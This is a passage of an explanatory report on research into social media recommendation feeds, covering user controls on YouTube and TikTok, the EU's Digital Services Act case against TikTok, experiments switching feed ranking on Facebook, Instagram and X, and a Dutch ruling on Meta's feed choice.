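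An improvement in the button is unlikely to explain the difference, because the studies' dates are too close. Liu, Wu and Resnick's bots kept pressing the button and watched nothing related, while Mozilla's volunteers carried on using YouTube as they liked. Mozilla also counted recommendations beside videos, where the bots' attempts had failed. A determined viewer can probably clear most of a topic from the homepage, but pressing the button occasionally does little. In Liu, Wu and Resnick's survey of 300 Americans, 44 per cent didn't know that "Not interested" existed.

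Ricks told Engadget that platforms could ask people what they want "versus just watching what they're doing". YouTube has since tested a prompt that lets viewers describe the feed they would like. Outside auditors have also begun to check its controls under the Digital Services Act, the European Union law on online platforms' duties. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a study of the audit reports, says that YouTube's auditors compared recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options influenced them. That is a low standard, since even the weakest button in Mozilla's test had some influence. *Beyond the Checkbox* also criticises the audits for overlooking how users experience the controls.

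Clearing the whole watch history seems to work better. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this to reuse their bots' accounts, and found no sign of the earlier topics when the next experiment began. But a viewer who clears everything to stop seeing medical horror stories also loses the recommendations they liked.

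## Whether TikTok users can get rid of a topic

YouTube viewers pick from a list of recommendations, but TikTok opens on the For You feed, which plays each video until the user swipes to the next. TikTok treats the time a user spends on each video as a sign of interest. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) quotes TikTok telling users that the best way to shape the feed is to "simply use and enjoy the app". This advice doesn't help someone who wants to see less of a topic but tends to watch it when it appears.

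TikTok also has a "Not interested" button, keyword filters and a way to refresh the feed. The button is easy to miss because it only appears when users open the Share menu or hold a finger on the video. Kaplan and colleagues at Northeastern University tested whether pressing it removes a topic, whether it works better than skipping videos, and what happens when an account starts watching videos on the topic again.

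### Accounts with the same history

Two TikTok accounts are hard to compare because each feed depends on what the account has already watched. The researchers solved this by cloning accounts. They ran the TikTok app on simulated Android phones and recorded the data it sent to TikTok as an account watched or skipped videos. They then altered the data to look as if it came from a new account and sent it again. TikTok personalised the new account's feed as though it had watched the same videos.

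To check the method, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 videos for each clone. TikTok offered the clones about as much cooking content as the original account, and far more than it offered three accounts with no history.

The audit covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. Cooking videos are common and mostly harmless, fitness videos are common but can make people unhappy with their bodies, and betting videos are rarer and may encourage gambling. ChatGPT used each video's description, hashtags and similar text to decide whether it was on the topic. It agreed with human raters about 95 per cent of the time but missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the figures for cooking are probably too low.

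The experiment had three phases of 200 videos each. In the first, an account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through the For You feed, watching every video on the topic in full and skipping the rest within two seconds. In the second, four clones of that account tried to get rid of the topic, two by skipping every video and two by watching the videos on the topic and then pressing "Not interested" on each one. In the third, one account from each pair carried on as before while the other went back to watching the topic. Kaplan and colleagues ran the experiment fifteen times, five for each topic.

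### Skipping and pressing the button

TikTok personalised the feeds quickly. Cooking videos made up 44.5 per cent of the feed for the account that watched them, compared with 8.5 per cent for an account that skipped everything. Betting also reached 44.5 per cent and fitness reached 38 per cent, each compared with a baseline of 1.5 per cent. The accounts never liked a video or followed anyone, so after the initial search, viewing time was almost the only information TikTok had about their interests.

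A separate test on clones of a cooking account compared three ways of responding to cooking videos:

| What the account did | Cooking as a share of the feed | Cooking videos in every 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | 61 |
| Skipped them | 16% | 32 |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% | 9 or 10 |

The feeds of the accounts that pressed the button did not contain significantly more or less cooking than a feed without personalisation. Those accounts had watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which would normally lead TikTok to recommend more. The button therefore outweighed the viewing time, at least while the accounts kept pressing it.

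In the fifteen main runs, skipping videos and pressing the button both made the topic appear less. The button worked significantly better than skipping in ten runs, and the other five showed no clear difference.

### When an account starts watching again

The third phase tested for what Kaplan and colleagues call a relapse. They counted one when the account that had gone back to watching a topic received significantly more of it than its twin, which was still skipping or pressing the button. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the topic's shares of the two feeds, and *p* is its share of both feeds together, the test is:

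*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / 200)

A relapse is counted only when *z* is above about 2.58, the threshold for 99 per cent confidence. If the account still pressing the button received 10 cooking videos out of 200, the other account would need about 25 to count as a relapse. An increase from 10 to 20 would not count, even though a user would probably notice it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
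|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All topics | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

Skipping videos did little to stop a topic from returning once an account began watching it again. The button worked better, but the topic still came back in a third of the runs when the account resumed watching. Betting returned least often, perhaps because TikTok has fewer betting videos to recommend and restricts some of them.

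When a topic returns to someone's feed after they rejected it, TikTok hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Someone tired of cooking videos in January may want them again in March, and would be annoyed if the feed ignored what they were watching. Someone trying to stop gambling may watch a betting clip late at night and still want TikTok to keep such videos away. Both people would leave the same pattern of viewing, so TikTok can't tell from viewing time alone which of them has changed their mind.

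The audit also didn't include accounts that stopped pressing the button without going back to the topic, so it can't show whether a rejected topic returns by itself.

### Scripted accounts and real users

Real users are less consistent than the accounts in the audit. They like and share videos, follow people and have several interests at once, and few would reject every video on a topic. A new interest may also push an old one out of their feed, which could make a topic easier to remove than it was in the audit. Kaplan and colleagues don't claim that people would get the same results, and TikTok may change how the button works.

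In earlier research, TikTok users complained that "Not interested" doesn't work. They could be right even though the audit found a large effect, because even ten betting videos in 200 may be too many for someone with a gambling problem. Tests on YouTube showed a similar contrast, with the same kind of button working much better for persistent bots than for Mozilla's volunteers.

### A sleep reminder that kept people watching

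Companies also change feeds without users asking, and the effects can last after the change ends. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users and a feed much like TikTok's.

In spring 2022 the platform ran a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. From 29 April to 6 May, the platform added a fixed bonus to the ranking scores of these videos for a random 10 per cent of users, but only between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus stopped once a user had received one reminder. Everyone else kept the normal ranking.

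Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18 per cent of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The campaign group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18 per cent more time overall. For a typical user, who spends 1.8 hours a day on the app, the overall increase would be a little over two minutes a day.

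Most people in the campaign group never received a reminder, so these averages understate the effect on those who did. If the increase came entirely from the extra people who received one, their use during those hours nearly doubled.

The effect shrank after the campaign. Night use remained 3.6 to 6.9 per cent higher for the next eight weeks. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, after which the difference was too small to detect.

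According to the researchers, a recommender that underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos rarely shows them any, so it gets few responses that could correct the estimate. In their explanation, the reminders broke this cycle by showing a celebrity to people who might otherwise not have seen one. The recommender used their responses to update its estimates of what they liked, and it kept using the updated estimates after the bonus ended.

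Changes in the feed fit this account. Games, anime and sport made up a larger share of recommendations, and books, cars and farming a smaller one. Kinds of video that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign tended to gain most. People also became more likely to watch what the platform recommended, across nearly all kinds of video. If the reminders had simply advertised celebrity content, this increase should have been concentrated in related videos. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the campaign's ranking bonus didn't affect, did not increase.

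The platform chose the groups at random, so the campaign probably caused the extra use. The explanation for this is less certain. In the eight weeks after the campaign, celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 0.6 per cent of its previous level, while the share for games rose by 3.9 per cent. The theory also predicts the largest change among people who had been receiving a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

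The extra night use could also partly explain the changes in the feed. The platform considers the time of day when it scores videos, and it may recommend more games and fewer farming videos at 2 a.m. Some people may simply have got used to staying up. Luo and colleagues argue that habit wouldn't reorganise the feed in this way, but they couldn't observe the recommender's updates directly.

If they are right, a small amount of new viewing can shift a feed for weeks. The campaign changed at most about one in 400 of the videos a typical user received in a day. Someone who rejects a topic and then watches one video about it could therefore get more of it than they expect, although the experiment didn't test that.

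### The European Commission's case against TikTok

The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and in 2026 it issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. The first, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Commission thought these features could put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

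The Commission judged TikTok's time-management tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them, and its parental controls ineffective because they require time and skill from parents. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports that the Commission wanted TikTok to disable features such as infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. The Chinese experiment is a reason to design such breaks carefully. A reminder that appears as a video in the feed gives the recommender more viewing data, while a screen that interrupts the feed does not have to.

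In July the European Commission objected that TikTok's accounts for minors are not safe enough, partly because a setting lets TikTok recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

The findings of 6 November, in press release IP/26/2361, deal most directly with getting rid of a topic. They concern "rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps returning to the same kind of video. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* gives sadness, isolation and body image as examples of topics that can become harmful when repeated endlessly. The Commission says TikTok neither assessed this risk properly nor did enough to reduce it. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that these are two separate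 duties under the Act.

Investigators deliberately studied videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" diaries, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). One such video may do no harm, but officials worried about people who see hundreds. The case is therefore about how TikTok ranks the videos, and the Commission isn't asking TikTok to remove them.

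Officials concluded that TikTok's methods for varying the feed didn't work, that refreshing it helped only briefly, and that "Not interested" stopped working after a while. They said they had obtained TikTok's internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos, with help from specialists in mental health and system design. They kept their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from getting around them, which also makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

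TikTok may have better evidence on whether its attempts to reduce repetition work. Martin describes an internal review, reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. This doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. But companies keep control groups to measure effects, so TikTok presumably knows how much the changes reduced repetition.

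The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026). *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's preliminary findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gave users "direct and intuitive control".

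TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its revenue, but ByteDance reportedly hoped to reach $186 billion in 2025. Six per cent of that would be about $11 billion.

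The Commission has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule.

### Whether the controls are ineffective

The audit contradicts part of the Commission's case. The Commission says that "Not interested" may not change the feed because TikTok puts viewing time ahead of a user's choice to see less of something. In the audit, the button reduced cooking videos to about their normal level even though the accounts had watched the videos they rejected.

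The officials' narrower claim, that the button stops working after a while, fits the audit better. Renewed viewing overrode earlier rejections in five of the fifteen runs. The other ten don't show that the effect lasts, because each phase was only 200 videos. Users of the Chinese platform receive that many in about half a day, based on an average of about 400 a day. The audit would therefore have missed any fading that took two weeks.

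Encouragement to lose weight is also harder to recognise than a cooking video, because it can appear in a recipe, a gym routine or a diary of someone's meals. A user who rejects one of these may keep getting the others. The audit didn't test sadness or weight loss, the topics that concern the Commission most, so its results don't rule out that the button works less well for them.

Kaplan and colleagues and the Commission could both be right, because the Commission also has to judge whether TikTok has reduced a risk across all its users, including those who don't use the button. Suppose the button removes 80 per cent of a topic for people who use it consistently, but only one in ten of the people affected does so. If everyone affected starts out seeing the same amount of the topic, the button removes only 8 per cent of the total.

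The audit therefore most clearly supports making the button easier to find. Removing viewing time from the ranking would go much further, and would probably have prevented most of the relapses, because the accounts gave hardly any other sign of renewed interest. But TikTok also counts likes, so someone who keeps liking weight-loss videos could still get more of them. People who never press anything would get a less personal feed, and many of them may be happy with their current one.

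TikTok could instead let users pause a topic, as Trattner proposes for news. Viewing time could still shape the rest of the feed, and users could end the pause early if they wanted the topic back. Someone trying to avoid betting videos could then watch one without ending the pause.

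## Facebook and X with the feed algorithm on and off

Pausing a topic leaves the rest of the feed ranked by the algorithm. Switching the algorithm off replaces the whole feed with posts from followed accounts in chronological order. Researchers switched it off for randomly chosen users of Facebook, Instagram and X and detected no effect on their political views. On X, they also switched it on for users who had been using the chronological feed, and some of those users' political views changed.

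### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. From late September to late December 2020, some consenting users got a chronological feed while others kept the default ranking. A news story reposted by plawiuk (2023), *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds*, puts the number of volunteers at around 40,000.

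People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and were less active there. On Facebook, as a share of what people saw, political content rose by 15.2 per cent and content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8 per cent. Political content made up about 14 per cent of what people with the ordinary feed saw, and untrustworthy sources about 3 per cent, so the chronological feed added roughly two posts of each kind in every hundred. Posts containing insults or slurs became rarer on Facebook, and posts from moderate friends became more common.

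The researchers found no significant effect on political knowledge, on how far apart people were on the issues, or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party.

How much that result rules out is open to argument. The economist Cunningham (2023) notes that the experiment could detect effects on affective polarisation down to about 0.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers are spread. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to just past the 51 per cent mark. But affective polarisation in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or roughly 0.03 a year. The average participant answered the survey after about six weeks on the new feed, so the experiment could have missed an effect nearly as large as a typical year's growth.

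The experiment also changed only the participants' feeds. Their friends kept the ranked feed, and publishers and politicians went on writing for it. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times larger than experiments like this can measure, but still doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

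#### The dispute over Meta's election measures

Meta temporarily changed its ranking around the election, while the experiment was running. Bagchi and colleagues raised this in a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, which had published the study. Random assignment still made the two groups comparable. But the comparison group used a ranking that Meta had adjusted for an unusually tense few weeks, so the result may not apply to the ranking people use in an ordinary month.

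This affects the findings about both content and attitudes. If Meta was pushing misinformation down in the ranked feed, the extra untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed partly reflect that temporary effort, and the usual gap may be smaller. Switching away from a ranked feed that was milder than usual would also do less to calm users down. The year before, Cunningham had made the related point that Facebook had already sharply cut partisan content when the experiment began.

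Facebook has since changed the feed again, making news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). The political scientist Munger at first hoped the experiment would be "the nail in the coffin" for what he saw as mistaken criticisms of "the algorithm", but in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough* he was more worried about how quickly such findings go out of date.

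The experiment is also limited because participants had already used ranked feeds, perhaps for years, and Guess and colleagues only took the ranking away. If the ranking had already affected these people in some lasting way, three months without it might not reveal that effect.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off. In 2023 X let users choose between a ranked tab, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers didn't need the company's help. The survey company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. About 76 per cent were using the default ranked feed, and 24 per cent had chosen the chronological one.

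The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them to stay on it. This created four groups, based on people's previous and assigned feeds. After an average of seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a second survey. The first two columns of the table show the effect of switching the ranking on, and the last two the effect of switching it off.

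| | Stayed chronological (626 people) | Moved to ranked (580) | Stayed ranked (1,918) | Moved to chronological (1,841) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

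Switching the ranking on moved answers to the three political questions 4.7 to 7.4 percentage points in a conservative direction. The difference on the Trump investigations was 5.5 points, or about 32 people in a group of 580. People who moved to the ranked feed scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who stayed on the chronological feed. An index of all the questions about policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

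Switching the ranking on made people somewhat more conservative about inflation, immigration or Ukraine, while switching it off had almost no effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side, at least over seven weeks.

#### What the ranking promoted

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the ranked feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. News organisations wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent of those in the ranked feed. The share from political activists was higher in the ranked feed, at about 27 per cent compared with 22 per cent.

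The conservative tilt was modest by comparison. Conservative posts rose from 14.6 to 17.1 per cent of the feed and liberal posts from 32 to 33 per cent, so the average participant still saw nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. It is therefore less clear why views moved to the right. The small rise in conservative posts may have been enough for people already inclined to agree with them, since Republicans and independents seemed to account for the change, while Democrats' views hardly moved. But seeing fewer news reports or more posts from activists could also have contributed, and the experiment changed all of these at once.

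### Why switching off might not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain this. The ranked feed shows users posts by strangers, and some users start following those strangers. When these users return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from the accounts they followed.

The researchers examined the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. Among people who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 per cent of those who moved to the ranked feed followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who stayed. The largest increase was in following conservative activists. The share following liberal accounts or news outlets did not change significantly. People who left the ranked feed went on following much the same kinds of account as people who stayed on it.

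The chronological feeds also differed at the end of the experiment. The share of posts by conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one. This difference almost directly measures the effect that remains after a user switches the ranked feed off.

These numbers come from few people, however. Only 270 of those who moved to the ranked feed had shared a username, so the difference in following conservative accounts comes to about ten people. The estimate for the chronological tab depends on the minority who ran the browser extension. Nobody in the experiment moved from chronological to ranked and back again, so the researchers inferred that the effect lasts by combining results from one group that gained the ranking and another that lost it.

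They also point to experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. If the accounts people follow are what matters, leaving should have a larger effect than switching off the ranking, because it cuts people off from those accounts. One such experiment, in 2018, reduced a measure of political polarisation. Cunningham is sceptical of that result because much of it came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook would naturally change the answer. Without that question, the effect was half as large and no longer statistically significant, so the experiment only weakly supports the explanation about followed accounts.

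#### The users who started without the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues' findings about switching the algorithm on come only from the 1,206 people who were already using the chronological feed. These people had rejected the default, and they were slightly older than other participants, more likely to have a degree and more likely to use X for serious news. People who choose their own settings may react differently when someone else changes them.

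The researchers tried to rule this out by giving more weight to people in one group who resembled the other, and the results held. This method adjusts for age, education and other things they had measured, but it can't adjust for an unmeasured trait such as wanting to be in control, as they acknowledge.

One pattern in the table favours their account. After seven weeks, people who had moved to the ranked feed gave political answers very similar to those of people who had used it all along. For instance, about 41 per cent of each group lacked a positive view of Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This would be expected if the ranking has most of its effect early and the effect persists. But the two groups were made up of rather different people, and the similarity could also be a coincidence.

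A better experiment would use new accounts. Researchers could start half of them on each feed, wait a few months, switch some accounts in each half to the other feed, and see whether the same people moved back.

#### Chance and dropouts

Most of the individual results are only moderately strong. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the feed made no difference, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. When Gauthier and colleagues grouped the survey questions by subject, the p-values for switching the algorithm on were 0.007 for Ukraine, 0.016 for policy priorities and 0.026 for the Trump investigations. Testing several subjects makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. A strict correction for three tests would lower the threshold to about 0.017, and the Trump result would no longer be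 significant.

The index that combines all the political questions avoids most of this problem, and its p-value is 0.004. This is good evidence that there was an effect, but the evidence for its size is much weaker. For example, the 95 per cent range for the effect on views of Zelensky is 1.8 to 13 percentage points.

The effects of switching the algorithm on and off differ in size as well as in statistical significance. If switching off had reversed the effect of switching on, the index should have moved 0.12 standard deviations in a liberal direction. It moved 0.02 in a conservative direction, and the published p-value implies a margin of error of less than 0.05 either way. The switching-off group was three times larger, so an effect of 0.12 would have been hard to miss.

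Dropouts could have distorted the comparison. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 18 per cent did not complete the second. People who had to change feeds were about two percentage points more likely to drop out. If the ranked feed had driven away the people it annoyed most, those who remained would look more conservative than the original group. The researchers recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left, and concluded that dropouts did not explain the findings.

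About 85 per cent of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers grouped people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which would normally make an effect look slightly smaller than it was.

#### Whether the result still applies to X

The experiment ran in the summer of 2023, months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. X has changed the ranking repeatedly since then. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the results could be different today, or in another political culture.

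Musk may not have caused the conservative tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the ranking promoted whatever was engaging, which happened to be more conservative at the time. If so, the same kind of system could push people to the left in another country or another year.

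The explanation about followed accounts is more likely to still hold after these changes than the direction of the effect, because it requires only that the feed shows people strangers they want to follow and that people rarely unfollow them.

### Whether users wanted what the ranking chose

The ranked feed kept people more engaged on both Facebook and X, but that doesn't show they preferred what it chose for them. To study users' preferences, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). They collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent from the accounts that person followed. Each participant judged all of the tweets in a random order, without being told which feed they came from.

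Participants rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranked feed's political tweets also expressed much more anger. Across all tweets, the ranked selection was more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and reading it left people feeling worse about their political opponents.

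Users were therefore getting roughly what they wanted from Twitter, except on politics. A service that measures success by total engagement, or even by average satisfaction, could easily miss this, because users' small overall preference for the ranked feed hides their dislike of the political tweets it selects.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility because people had mainly rejected tweets by the other side and attacks on their own side. Attacks on their opponents remained about as common as before. A feed that follows stated preferences may be more pleasant but also more one-sided.

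That finding is based on only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. People might have welcomed civil posts from the other side if the selection had included more of them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side.

#### Values and replies

In the autumn of 2024, X's ranking still diverged from what users said they cared about. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature. They then used an AI model to identify the values expressed in the posts available to those users.

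Posts from accounts that people followed matched those people's values reasonably well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ranking tended to promote ones that expressed values the person cared about less, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats, at −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. In a repeat of the study, the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

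The researchers suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they objected to. Twitter's 2023 code gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a like, so arguing with a post could lead the feed to show a user more posts they object to. The evidence is suggestive at best. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions the researchers recorded, and they say the explanation still needs an experiment. X has since cut the weight of replies, which should weaken the effect if the researchers are right.

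### Moving hostile posts up or down

Turning off the feed algorithm removes everything its ranking does, including the parts people like. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept X's ranking but changed the position of one kind of post. The study later appeared in *Science* as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

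Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For you" feed before it reached the screen. An AI model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight. For some people the extension moved these posts far down the feed, where they could still be reached by scrolling. For others it added more of them from other participants' feeds.

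The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, and the first three served as a baseline. 1,256 people finished it, including comparison groups whose feeds stayed the same. They rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), both in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer one the day after the experiment. The surveys in the feed also asked them to rate their emotions from 0 to 100.

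| Difference from the comparison group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 points | −2.6 points |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

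Two points out of 100 is a small change in how people feel, but Stanford University (2025) compares it to the change in American attitudes over about three years. The 95 per cent range for the effect of moving posts down is wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, and nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the day after the experiment.

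Adding hostile posts had about as much effect as nearly eliminating them, although it changed far fewer posts. People saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. One treatment removed roughly 15 of those, and the other added about four. Adding a few hostile posts may do more harm than removing the same number does good, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on this.

Most participants (74 per cent) noticed no effect on their experience of X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also shows how easily a company could make the same change, in either direction, without its users realising.

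Moving the posts had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, though the study was too small to rule out slight decreases. If that held on a larger scale, X could reduce hostility without people using it much less. By contrast, Guess and colleagues found that a chronological feed substantially reduced time on Facebook and Instagram. The participants in the X study were all Democrats or Republicans who used X on a computer during an election campaign and already saw a fair amount of politics, so other users might respond less.

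#### Why the two X experiments differ on hostility

Piccardi and colleagues changed people's feelings about the other party in a week, while Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect in seven weeks. The results are compatible because the experiments changed the feed in different ways. Piccardi and colleagues removed only the most hostile posts, and almost all of them. Gauthier and colleagues replaced one whole feed with another, and both contained plenty of politics. Hostile posts may have been more common in the ranked feed, as they were in the feeds that Milli and colleagues examined, but the difference was probably much smaller than the reduction Piccardi and colleagues made.

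The same reasoning applies to the Facebook experiment. The chronological feed contained fewer insults but more politics and more untrustworthy sources. These changes may have had opposite effects on people's feelings, so the lack of an overall effect doesn't show that each change was harmless.

Researchers can also repeat browser-extension experiments when a platform changes its ranking. Tucker and Allen note in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* that companies rarely agree to collaborate, and that even when they do, later changes to the platform may invalidate the findings.

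### What an off switch leaves in place

X's ranked feed can still affect what people see after they switch to the chronological feed, because they may have followed accounts it recommended. If a new user follows 40 such accounts over a year and then switches, posts by strangers disappear at once and news organisations they follow become more visible. But the 40 accounts stay in the feed, and those that post most often may take up even more space than before.

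Users can unfollow accounts they found through recommendations, so the effect isn't permanent, but few people remember why they followed someone a year ago. A platform could record which accounts a user found this way and offer to list them when the user switches the ranking off. This would cost the platform little and let the user decide which recommendations had been good. It wouldn't change opinions the user had already formed, but those may not need correcting, since people are entitled to be persuaded by what they read.

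If the first months on a ranked feed matter most, the default for new accounts matters more than a switch that people find later. About three-quarters of the participants on X were using the company's default feed. Asking new users to pick a feed when they sign up would let them choose before the ranking influences whom they follow. None of the experiments tested this, and it would work only if the platform kept to the user's choice, which was the issue in a Dutch ruling on Meta's feeds.

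Switching the algorithm off also has drawbacks that depend on the platform. On Facebook in 2020, it brought more posts from untrustworthy sources, at least compared with the ranking Meta was using during the election. On X in 2023, it more than doubled the share of posts from news organisations. Someone who mainly wants less hostility might do better with a setting that moves hostile posts down and leaves the rest of the ranking alone. Piccardi and colleagues have shown that this is possible without the company's help, although their extension worked only in a desktop browser and somebody still had to define what counts as hostile. Such a setting would give users more control if they could inspect it and turn it off, but not if a company applied it to everyone without telling them.

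## European rights to keep a chosen feed and to contest removals

In 2025, Facebook and Instagram users in the Netherlands could switch to a chronological feed, but both apps returned to the ranked one when a user closed and reopened them. That October, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to preserve users' choice of feed. The court relied on the Digital Services Act (DSA), which also lets people challenge the removal of their posts. Users must find a setting or file a complaint to benefit from these rights.

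The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each member country has its own regulator, alongside the European Commission.

### A feed that switched itself back

In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and groups from other countries complained to the Irish regulator about Meta's feeds. Bits of Freedom also asked Meta to respect users' choice of feed. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that Meta refused and talks failed. Bits of Freedom therefore went to court in September, using a fast procedure for provisional orders because the Netherlands was about to elect a new parliament.

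Meta did offer the other feed, but Bits of Freedom (2025) said the company hid it behind a logo and removed direct access to private messages for anyone who chose it. The choice also ended when a user moved to another section of the app, such as from the home page to Reels, which shows short videos.

The case depended on three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA). Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including which criteria matter most and why. They must also describe any options users have for changing the ranking. Platforms that offer several options must let users choose between them directly and easily from the place where the ranked items appear.

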